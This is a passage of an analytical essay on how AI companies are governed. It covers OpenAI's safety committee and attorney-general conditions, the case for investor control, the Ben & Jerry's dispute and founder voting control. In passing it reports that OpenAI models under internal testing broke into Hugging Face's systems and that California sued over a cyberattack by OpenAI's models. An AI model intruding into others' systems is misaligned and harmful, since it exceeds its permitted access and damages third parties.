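The two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) noted. Each office agreed not to object to the deal if OpenAI met a list of conditions, but neither formally approved it. The two lists largely match. The table gives the main conditions from the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Its last column draws largely on a September compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), with updates for later events.

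| Subject | What OpenAI must do | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board of OpenAI Group | Let the Foundation alone appoint directors, and let it remove them | In force |
| Safety and security decisions | Have directors consider only the mission | In the company's charter, but the scope is not public |
| SSC | Let the committee require safety measures, including a halt to a release | In force, but the contract behind it is not public |
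| Nonprofit-only directors | Keep the SSC's chair and, within a year, at least one other Foundation director off OpenAI Group's board | Met in September 2026 |
| Independent directors | Have a majority on OpenAI Group's board and fill three committees with them | No public list of committee members as of September |
| Notice | Give 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for itself | No known case as of September |
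| Meetings | Send senior managers to meet California's office quarterly, and Foundation directors twice a year | Details not public |
| Public report | Report at least yearly on progress toward the mission | No known report |

Other shareholders can also remove directors of OpenAI Group by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the shares. If every share counted equally, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about nine-tenths of that stock, so the others would have needed support from Microsoft, which held 27% of the company. The Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors can remove a director they consider too cautious but can't install one of their own.

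The Foundation's rights come from its Class N stock. As long as it keeps this stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. The attorneys general would presumably get notice of such a decision as a change of control, and California could hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense. But notice alone wouldn't let them block the decision, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court and argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties or the agreement.

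The recapitalization narrowed the attorneys general's reach, because they oversee charities rather than public benefit corporations and the nonprofit no longer manages the business. But they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them. Not For Private Gain suggested this might bring more oversight in practice than the old structure did. In November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on other grounds, over a cyberattack by OpenAI's models.

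### How a release decision reaches the SSC

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company first assesses how dangerous a model's abilities are and recommends safeguards. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

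The group only advises, so Altman or his stand-in can reject its recommendations. The SSC can then demand more safeguards or stop the release, but none of the published conditions lets the SSC release a model that Altman wants to hold back.

It is less clear whether a release needs the SSC's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The memorandum promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which suggests that approval is required. The framework mentions only "oversight", which could mean that the committee has to object to stop a release. The difference matters if the committee is too busy, divided or poorly informed to respond, because its silence would block a release only if approval is required. In court testimony in May 2026, Kolter, the SSC's chair, referred to the committee's "final review" of models, which fits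 an approval requirement better.

OpenAI wrote its current framework in April 2025, before the recapitalization. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the framework in September 2026, it still didn't distinguish the Foundation from OpenAI Group or mention that the SSC could halt a model below the thresholds. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework. In May, it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, but described the older document as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework narrower and weaker, but California can penalize OpenAI for violating it.

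The Foundation's board can also change the SSC's authority. It must notify California's attorney general before any material change, but it doesn't need permission. The committee's independence from the business therefore depends on the board's independence.

### What counts as safety and security

The phrase "safety and security" determines both when OpenAI Group's directors must ignore profit and which of the company's actions need the SSC's approval, so a narrow reading of it would limit both protections.

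For most decisions, OpenAI Group's directors balance the same three interests as directors of any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, under which directors balance all three interests even when a model might be dangerous. OpenAI's rule also excludes the Foundation's financial interest as a stockholder. Directors can't justify a risky release by saying it would raise the value of the Foundation's shares, though a director might argue that the extra charity this money could fund is part of the mission.

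Suppose OpenAI could train a model more cheaply with a method that makes the model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. If this is a safety decision, the savings are irrelevant and the SSC can refuse. If it is an engineering decision, the directors can weigh the savings against the loss of monitoring, and the SSC may never see it. A military contract raises the same problem, and Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Lobbying against a safety law probably falls outside the phrase, although profit and the mission could easily conflict there.

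The published texts settle only part of this. The California Attorney General secured language covering model "development and deployment", so the SSC's oversight should extend to the training and testing of unreleased models. This became important in July 2026, when models being tested internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Oversight of releases alone would have applied too late to prevent the break-in. The mission-only duty also applies to everything the SSC's members do in that role, so the committee may be able to make a disputed matter a safety matter by taking it up.

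But the SSC can take up only the issues it knows about, so if managers make the first decision about what counts as a safety question, they also decide how much of their work it can check. The SSC's powers come from a September 2024 written decision of the nonprofit's board and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, neither of which is public. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders don't know what that practice was. California's attorney general has a right to see the contract, so the state may know where the SSC's authority ends.

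The mission gives directors wide discretion. Gioino (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI removed all references to safety from its mission statement when it restructured. The memorandum keeps the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and Not For Private Gain found no public change since the restructuring, so the accounts may concern different documents. Either way, a director who has to consider only whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" could sincerely favor a fast release, for example because the model might speed up medical research.

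The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from the company's earlier years, is more specific about safety. In it, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. The attorneys general required OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as its guide to carrying out the mission. However, the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concluded that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

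### Whether the Foundation is independent of the business

The Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. That board can dismiss Altman, but he helps govern the Foundation, which can replace the board. If all eleven directors vote and a simple majority decides, the two who serve only the Foundation need four of the other nine to vote with them to change OpenAI Group's board.

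OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This defense has some merit, because directors who serve on both boards routinely learn about the business, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask the company for information. Two separate boards might also fight over every major decision, which would make the company harder to run and harder for partners to rely on. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the recapitalization, described the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

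Someone who sits on both boards must serve the mission and the public as a Foundation director, but as a director of OpenAI Group must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security. The attorneys general's remedy is annual training on these duties, provided by the business's own chief compliance officer together with outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the roles separate. It argued that if most of them were loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's board would protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft and do little for the public. Founders of ordinary companies use special voting rights to protect themselves from shareholders in the same way.

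Kolter, a computer scientist, is the clearest exception to the overlap. He can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees but cannot vote. He also receives the board's regular materials and any extra material it gets on AI safety. The memorandum guarantees these rights only to the SSC's chair.

Not For Private Gain's September review criticized OpenAI for not yet naming a second nonprofit-only director. OpenAI named one on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. The company had originally planned to move an existing director off the business's board, and the California memorandum refers to a "current" director, but Christiano was a new director. Delaware's version requires only two such directors, and even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that marked the agreement's first anniversary,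 accepts that the appointment met the requirement. Appointing Christiano may have done more for the SSC than the original plan, since moving a sitting director would have added nobody with new expertise.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would stay out of the center's model evaluations and all of its work on OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

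His appointment gives the SSC a second member with no duty to OpenAI Group's shareholders, but such members may still be a minority. In September 2024, the committee consisted of Kolter and three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, according to a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. All three later joined OpenAI Group's board. If they are still on the committee and nobody else has joined, they outnumber the two nonprofit-only members.

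Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the July appointments of David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to a possible stock market listing. Both men run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A customer that has built its services on OpenAI's models might lose out if the SSC halts a release. But it also has reason to want those models to be secure, so the conflict is less direct than an investor's.

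Other ties involve ownership. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites court documents showing that D'Angelo and Altman own stock in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. These ties don't necessarily disqualify the directors. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's board to have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the board itself decides which directors meet that requirement. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its conflict of interest policy.

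The SSC may also lack the staff to do its job. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programs but still had no chief executive. Taylor, its chair, testified in 2026 that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation doesn't have to conduct, but this was still an odd description of a body that can veto unsafe models.

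The Foundation could fix a shortage of staff. OpenAI Group must lend it, free of charge, the employees and technology it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Borrowed employees would still depend on the business for their careers, so the SSC would probably need some experts of its own.

### The first mission report

The annual public report was supposed to let outsiders check some of this. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, more than a month after the recapitalization's first anniversary. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so it is unclear whether the report is late. OpenAI could reasonably finish its first year before reporting on it, but if "annually" means that no more than a year should pass without a report, it has missed the deadline.

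The memorandum also requires only that the report show progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could fill it with the Foundation's grants and the number of people who use ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain asked for the contract terms that define "safety and security", an account of when the SSC had used its powers, and figures for the staff and money available to the committee. It also asked how directors handle conflicts between their two roles, including whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

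In June, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Selling shares to the public would not alone end the Foundation's control, because the Class N stock would keep its rights unless the Foundation gave them up. The SSC's approval right is less certain to survive a listing because it rests on a private contract. OpenAI would have to describe the voting rights of each class of stock in a public prospectus, so before the public sees a mission report, investors may learn how much control the Foundation intends to keep.

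## The case for investor control

The argument for investor control begins with the investors who fund the models, not with harm to the public, as the argument for mission guardians does. If a company gives up a profitable release, its investors lose money. Supporters of investor control object to leaving that decision to mission guardians, who lose nothing by it and choose their own successors.

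Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, develop this argument at length in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). They find the same conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company raises billions of dollars from investors who want a return, then lets self-appointed people decide how much of that return to sacrifice for humanity. Fried and Reiter call these people "agents without principals". A principal is someone an agent works for and who can dismiss the agent, as shareholders can dismiss directors. People who choose their own successors have no principal.

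A company can tie a manager's bonus to profit, but it can't easily tie one to benefit to humanity, because nobody has a comparable measure of it. The law also does little to constrain directors. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, directors are safe from challenge over how they balance the three interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit only a fifth of the weight.

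Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with stock will wear them down. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen, but they add that guardians may do too much. Their term "double trouble" describes guardians who harm investors and also defeat their own mission as they see it. They find it at two of the three companies they identify with such guardians: OpenAI, whose board tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. (Fried discloses that he was once an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.)

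### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and built progressive causes into the business. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to give the company an independent board. Unilever appointed two of the eleven directors. The other nine chose their own colleagues and successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

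The agreement gave the independent directors primary responsibility for the company's social mission and let them block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements mostly private. The board says it once persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory.

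The break came over Israel. A company owned by Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under license since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the occupied West Bank. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license at the end of 2022, because selling in the occupied territory conflicted with its values. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a line saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

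More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that seven states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. The article names only six of them, and Fried and Reiter's list adds Colorado. The states sold existing securities to other investors, so the sales did not cost Unilever $1 billion. The holdings were worth less than 1% of the company's value of about $150 billion.

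In June 2022 Unilever overrode the board by giving Zinger permanent rights to the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The board sued within days (Van Voris, 2022, *Ben & Jerry’s independent board votes to sue parent Unilever*). The two sides settled that December, but the board sued again in 2024 over missed payments and alleged censorship, which Unilever denied. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum, which moved the risk to Magnum's shareholders. Florida then replaced Unilever with Magnum on its list of companies under scrutiny, according to Yahoo Finance's *Ben & Jerry's Investments Remain on Ice*.

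Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors hurt Unilever's investors and made permanent the sales they had wanted to stop. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, because the directors themselves went to court over Zinger's deal. But they failed partly because, although they could start a public fight, they didn't control the contracts, staff or money they needed to win it. A federal judge who dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over the affair found that Unilever had ultimate control over whether to carry out the board's decision, according to The New Arab's *Unilever wins shareholder case over Ben & Jerry's Israel boycott*.

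Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no way to remove them. The later history of Ben & Jerry's makes that label doubtful. Around the time of the spin-off, Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In August 2026 a judge dismissed most of the 2024 lawsuit, holding that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, though they could challenge the new eligibility rules (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Cohen said the company had added them improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s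 legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

Fried and Reiter wrote before that ruling but anticipated the point. They reply that the term limit was under legal challenge and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. That fairly describes what Unilever faced in 2021, but it also means that the guardians' protection lasted only until an owner was willing to test it.

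The case better supports their worry about open-ended missions. The documents establishing the company's new arrangement listed eleven social priorities, mostly about sustainability, philanthropy and farming, and described the mission as "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside that mission. The merger agreement did let the mission evolve in keeping with its history, which gave the directors some basis for their position. OpenAI's mission of benefiting "all of humanity" would give a future board far more discretion.

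### How much the dispute cost Unilever

Gioino put the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably explains only a small part of the fall.

Estimates of Unilever's losses after the boycott announcement grow with the length of the period measured. SWFI's *Ice Cream Maker Ben & Jerry’s Israeli Boycott Threatens Unilever’s Market Cap* (2021) put the loss at nearly $14 billion in mid-September. *Ben and Jerry's Israel Boycott Is Harming Unilever Shares* (Moynihan, 2021) put it at about $20 billion by November, with the New York shares down 13%. The $26 billion figure came from Israel's Channel 12, which measured a six-month fall of 20.7%. Even JNS's *Unilever posts $26 billion in losses since announcing boycott*, which reported that figure, described the losses as "not directly connected to boycott" and mentioned missed profit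 targets.

Two other pieces of bad news fell within those six months. On July 22, three days after the Ben & Jerry's announcement, Unilever warned that rising commodity costs would squeeze its profit margin. Its London shares fell 5.9% that day, and both Nayar, reporting for Reuters, and Mellor (2021), in *Unilever is adding a new ingredient to its ice cream*, attributed the fall to the warning. According to a shareholder complaint described by ESM Magazine, the US-traded shares fell nearly 8% over six days. Subtracting the July 22 drop leaves about 2%, or roughly $3 billion. This estimate is crude because it mixes two listings and because some of the selling on July 22 may have been about Israel. Fried and Reiter's figure of almost $10 billion covers the same few days, and they acknowledge that Unilever released disappointing results at about that time.

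The second piece of news was Unilever's £50 billion offer for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Unilever's shares fell more than 7% on January 17, 2022 (Aripaka, Weir and Barbaglia, *Unilever signals pursuit of GSK consumer arm; shares fall*, 2022). Bloomberg's *Activist Hedge Fund Trian Builds Stake in Unilever* (2022) called that week the stock's worst since March 2020. The $26 billion figure appeared midway through that week, on January 19. Unilever then said it would not raise its offer, and its US-listed shares rose 10.1% (The Pharma Letter, *Unilever won't up bid for GSK consumer unit*, 2022). If Channel 12 was using the same listing, that rise alone would have cut the six-month fall to about 13% and the loss to about $16 billion.

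Savir (2022), in *Following Boycott on Israel, Unilever Shares in Unprecedented Dive*, noted that shares in Nestlé, a major competitor, rose 5% over the same six months. This suggests that Unilever's shares fell for reasons specific to the company rather than the industry, but the GSK offer was also specific to Unilever, so the comparison can't rule it out as a cause.

Share prices may also not reflect costs that build up slowly, such as those from years of lawsuits. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever stock, urged its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, though the failed GSK offer had also damaged him. A cost in the low billions is a plausible guess, but the timing doesn't support a figure of $20 billion. Fried and Reiter don't need the larger number, because a parent company has good reason to worry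 if the directors of one small subsidiary can cost it even $1 billion.

### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's investors run less risk of double trouble than OpenAI's. The Trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when deciding on safety and security. The Trust also has fewer vetoes. Before the listing, some board decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the consent of a director chosen by investors. The Trust's four directors out of seven made up 57%, which fell short of that threshold.

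The main reason is the termination power, assuming it survived the listing. Trustees who know investors can remove them have a reason to compromise. They might settle for a month of extra testing or a release to a few customers instead of insisting on an indefinite halt. Investors have a reason to accept a compromise, because gathering a large majority to abolish a safety body would be slow and embarrassing. Fried told Gioino he expects that "the guardians will back off" if investors strongly dislike a plan.

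One objection is that trustees whom investors could remove would also back down when they were right. Investors would gain most by removing them when a release would be very profitable, which is also when the company most needs someone willing to refuse.

The invented figures used earlier for Anthropic's argument ($10 billion in profit from a release, against an accident that would cost the owners $200 billion and everyone else $2 trillion) show how large this problem could be. The owners gain on average if the chance of an accident is below 5%, but the release does more harm than good overall if the chance is above about 0.45%. Between those two numbers, investors would profit on average by removing a trustee who was right to object. If the release earned $50 billion, the range would be about 2.3% to 25%.

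Fried and Reiter answer that a large majority of investors is unlikely to oppose the trustees when humanity is actually at risk, and that those who did oppose them might still fear public anger or government intervention. This argument is persuasive if the danger is obvious, because investors would be in danger too. But a dispute would more likely concern a small probability that nobody could measure well. Trustees might estimate the risk at 2% and investors at 0.2%, and the investors could sincerely call the trustees unreasonable.

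Compromise may also be invisible to the public. If trustees drop an objection because they expect to lose a vote, the vote never happens and the objection stays private.

A high threshold for terminating the Trust gives trustees some protection. In February 2026, each of Anthropic's seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company, or about 13% together. If termination required 85% of all shares, the founders would have needed only a few percent more to block it. But trustees who rely on the founders for protection are in a weak position to stop a release that the founders want.

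Fried and Reiter accept that a termination power makes guardians more likely to do too little. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether doing too little is worse than doing too much. Protecting the owner makes sense at an ice cream company, where a timid guardian does limited damage. But a timid guardian at an AI company could allow an irreversible disaster, so the case for a termination power is much weaker there than the Ben & Jerry's example suggests. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement is still untested.

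### Foundation-owned companies

Fried and Reiter say that guardians of this kind had been tried only once before, at Ben & Jerry's. Yet foundations control some large, long-lived companies, especially in Denmark. Fried and Reiter cite Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) for the many successful Danish examples, which include the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Novo Nordisk has public investors in Denmark and the United States, but a foundation appoints most of its directors. In the United States, a charitable trust that supports a school has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey.

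These companies also have self-appointed people in control, but Fried and Reiter exclude them because the controlling bodies need profit to carry out their missions. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep the school funded. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, and to fund medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes. A fall in profit would hurt the foundation along with other shareholders.

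| Company | Who controls it or guards its mission | Outside investors | Effect of lower profit on the mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | Yes | Less money for research and grants |
| Hershey | A charitable trust | Yes | Less money for the school |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust | No | Less money for the nonprofit that owns the other shares |
| Ben & Jerry's | An independent board with limited powers | Unilever, then Magnum | Could be the price of taking a stand |
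| OpenAI | A foundation with a large stake | Yes | Less money for grants, but could be the price of safety |
| Anthropic | A trust with no stake | Yes | Could be the price of safety |

"Only once before" is therefore true under a narrow definition, which requires a company to have outside investors, guardians who choose their own successors, and a mission sharply at odds with profit from the start. This excludes Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have no outside investors. The definition is reasonable for studying the conflict between mission and profit, but it leaves three companies, one of which hasn't failed, and that is too few to estimate a failure rate.

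The foundation-owned companies are evidence against the broader claim that people who choose their own successors can't be trusted to control a business with outside investors. Such people control Novo Nordisk and Hershey, and neither company has had the kind of crisis that Fried and Reiter describe. But these companies' missions seldom require them to give up a great deal of profit, so they don't show whether such people would handle that decision well.

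Investors in Hershey and in Danish companies also have legal protection that OpenAI's investors lack under its rule on safety decisions. Hershey is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors must put stockholders first, and Danish directors can be liable for losses they negligently cause the company.

Like Novo Nordisk's foundation, the OpenAI Foundation funds its grants from its stake in the business, so a costly halt would reduce what its directors can give away. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors slightly less willing to sacrifice profit. Anthropic's trustees have no such incentive, and if it weren't for the termination power, they might cause investors more trouble than OpenAI's directors.

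### The losses that investors leave out

Fried and Reiter judge guardians by what happens to investors and by the guardians' own aims, and don't try to measure the effect on everyone else. They say they don't know whether insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society, and they accept that AI could be a major threat to humanity. Their paper is therefore better evidence about the risk of buying shares in these companies than about who should control them.

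If the people who bear a loss should make the decision, the public also has a claim to make it, because it would bear most of the damage from an accident like the one above.

Investors have also agreed to the arrangement, but the public has not. Unilever signed the 2000 agreement, and OpenAI told investors in its earlier for-profit company that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Someone who buys shares on those terms has a weak complaint when guardians use their powers. Fried rightly answers that investors can't foresee who the guardians will be in 20 years, as Unilever couldn't in 2000. But a shareholder who dislikes the new guardians can usually sell, even if at a loss, while the public has no such way to avoid the risk of an accident.

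Some harm to outsiders reaches investors through customers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that companies lose customers and investors when they abandon their social commitments, citing a 17% fall in Target's stock after the retailer retreated from its diversity policies. As with Unilever, one company's share price is weak evidence that the policy caused the fall. Customers can punish only the harm they notice, so their pressure does little to prevent a rare accident that hasn't happened yet.

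Fried and Reiter's better reply is that guardians at one or two companies may not protect the public much. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model, a rival without guardians can sell something similar. How much this matters depends on the danger. If any model with a certain ability is dangerous, a halt at one company only delays the danger until a rival catches up. If the danger is that the company's own model is flawed or could be stolen, a halt removes that danger whatever rivals do.

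Competition weakens the case for guardians without strengthening the case for investors, because investors would have the same reason to release the model at every company. Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on most companies to install guardians voluntarily, at least not ones investors can't remove.

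## The case for founder control

Founders who keep control of a listed company take investors' money but ask them to give up most of their say over how it is spent. Larry Page made the classic case for this in a letter in Google's 2004 prospectus. He wrote that outside pressure too often tempts companies "to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly market expectations". He and his co-founder Sergey Brin therefore held shares that carried ten votes each. Page openly acknowledged that new investors in Google would have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions".

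SpaceX makes a similar case for AI. It told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it might fund long-term projects even when other uses of the money would pay off sooner, and that its AI data centers would need several years to produce a steady profit. Directors who feared losing their seats might cancel such projects after a bad quarter.

Founders also claim to understand the technology better than the people who might overrule them. SpaceX describes Elon Musk's leadership, vision and expertise as "critical to the development of our technologies". The claim is plausible for a company whose biggest decisions are technical, since few shareholders can judge whether a new way of training models will work. But SpaceX wrote this in a warning about what it would lose if Musk died or left, so it was also acknowledging that depending on him is a risk.

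Finally, supporters argue that founder control makes it clear who is in charge. OpenAI's partners lacked that certainty in November 2023, when they spent four days not knowing who would run the company. SpaceX expects its structure to discourage hostile bids and make a would-be buyer negotiate with the company first. In a 2019 meeting that leaked to The Verge, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta employees that without voting control there were "several points where I would've been fired". One was in 2006, when he refused to sell the company to Yahoo for about $1 billion.

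Founder control could also protect the public, but only if the founder wants to. The bidder Hart and Zingales describe, who buys a company to drop its costly commitments, can't succeed if the founder refuses to sell. A founder can also turn down a profitable but dangerous release without fearing dismissal.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs only about 9% of the company's shares for a majority of the votes. Meta (2026) counted 1.76 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten, at its annual meeting in May. The Class B shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's, made up 16% of the shares present but 66% of the votes.

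A proposal to give every Meta share one vote failed with 26.5% support, according to corpgov's newsletter summary of the meeting, *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion of the 5.18 billion votes present. If he cast them all against the proposal, at least 78% of the other votes supported it. The same calculation suggests that a narrow majority of the other votes opposed John Elkann, a director who kept his seat with 82.7% of the total.

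Page and Brin need even less stock. About 45% of Alphabet's shares are Class C, which has no votes. If a fraction *c* of a company's shares has no votes, founders with ten-vote shares hold a majority of the votes once those shares exceed (1 − *c*)/11 of the company, or about 5% at Alphabet. Page and Brin have 52.7% of the votes through shares that make up roughly 6% of the company.

Non-voting stock also keeps the founders' majority from shrinking when the company pays its staff in shares. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board asked for another 200 million non-voting Class C shares for its employee stock plan. If Alphabet issued that many one-vote shares instead, the founders' portion of the votes would fall to about 52%. SpaceX has also authorized 10 billion non-voting shares, though it had issued none when it listed.

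Alphabet's founders have a majority of the votes only when they vote together, and neither runs the company. Sundar Pichai is chief executive, and John Hennessy, an independent director, chairs the board. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without dismissing either of the founders, whose combined votes control the board's seats.

The cover of SpaceX's prospectus put founder Elon Musk's share of the votes at 82.4%, while a table inside put it at 84.4% because it counted options he hadn't yet exercised. His share has probably risen since, because Class B shares lose their extra votes when a holder sells them, which leaves the remaining holders with a larger share of the votes. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports 5.33 billion Class B shares as of mid-October, down from about 5.7 billion in the prospectus. If Musk still has the stock he had in June, which he agreed not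 to sell for 366 days, he now has about 86% of the votes and 45% of the shares.

Musk can already vote 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that he will keep only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reported that a billion shares depend on SpaceX putting a colony of a million people on Mars.

| Company | Founders' votes | Shares behind those votes | Smallest stake that would still control the board |
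| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 61% | About 13% of the company | About 9% |
| Alphabet | 52.7%, between two founders | About 6% | About 5% |
| SpaceX | About 86% | About 45% | No fixed minimum |

Controlling SpaceX's board requires no minimum percentage of its stock, because Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as a single Class B share exists. On a board of eight, they elect five. If Musk kept one million Class B shares and he and everyone else converted all the others to ordinary stock, the shares he kept would be less than 0.01% of SpaceX, but he could still choose most of its directors.

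The rule that only Class B shareholders can remove Musk from his posts would also survive. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* pointed out that boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, even at companies with supervoting founders. Directors who tried to use that power might soon lose their seats, but the attempt would at least make the dispute public. SpaceX's directors don't have that power. Musk can also pass Class B shares to relatives and certain trusts without losing the extra votes, so his family could inherit control.

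### What became of founders' commitments

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, whose purpose included a positive effect on society and the environment. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had given up this status by May 9, 2024, without announcing it. Less than three months before that date, Musk had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

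The change may have made little practical difference, because directors of a benefit corporation have wide discretion and a founder who controls the votes can choose directors who share his views. But the change does show how easily a controlling founder can drop a commitment that no independent party enforces. xAI needed only the approval of its board and shareholders, while OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general for nearly a year to change its structure.

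xAI then bought the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's accounts treat both deals as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. xAI's developers now work inside a rocket and satellite company, and its original public benefit purpose no longer binds anyone.

DeepMind's founders wanted stronger limits on Google's control than Google would accept. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure like those that nonprofits use. They argued that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, as DeepMind told its staff in April 2021.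 According to Olson, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group.

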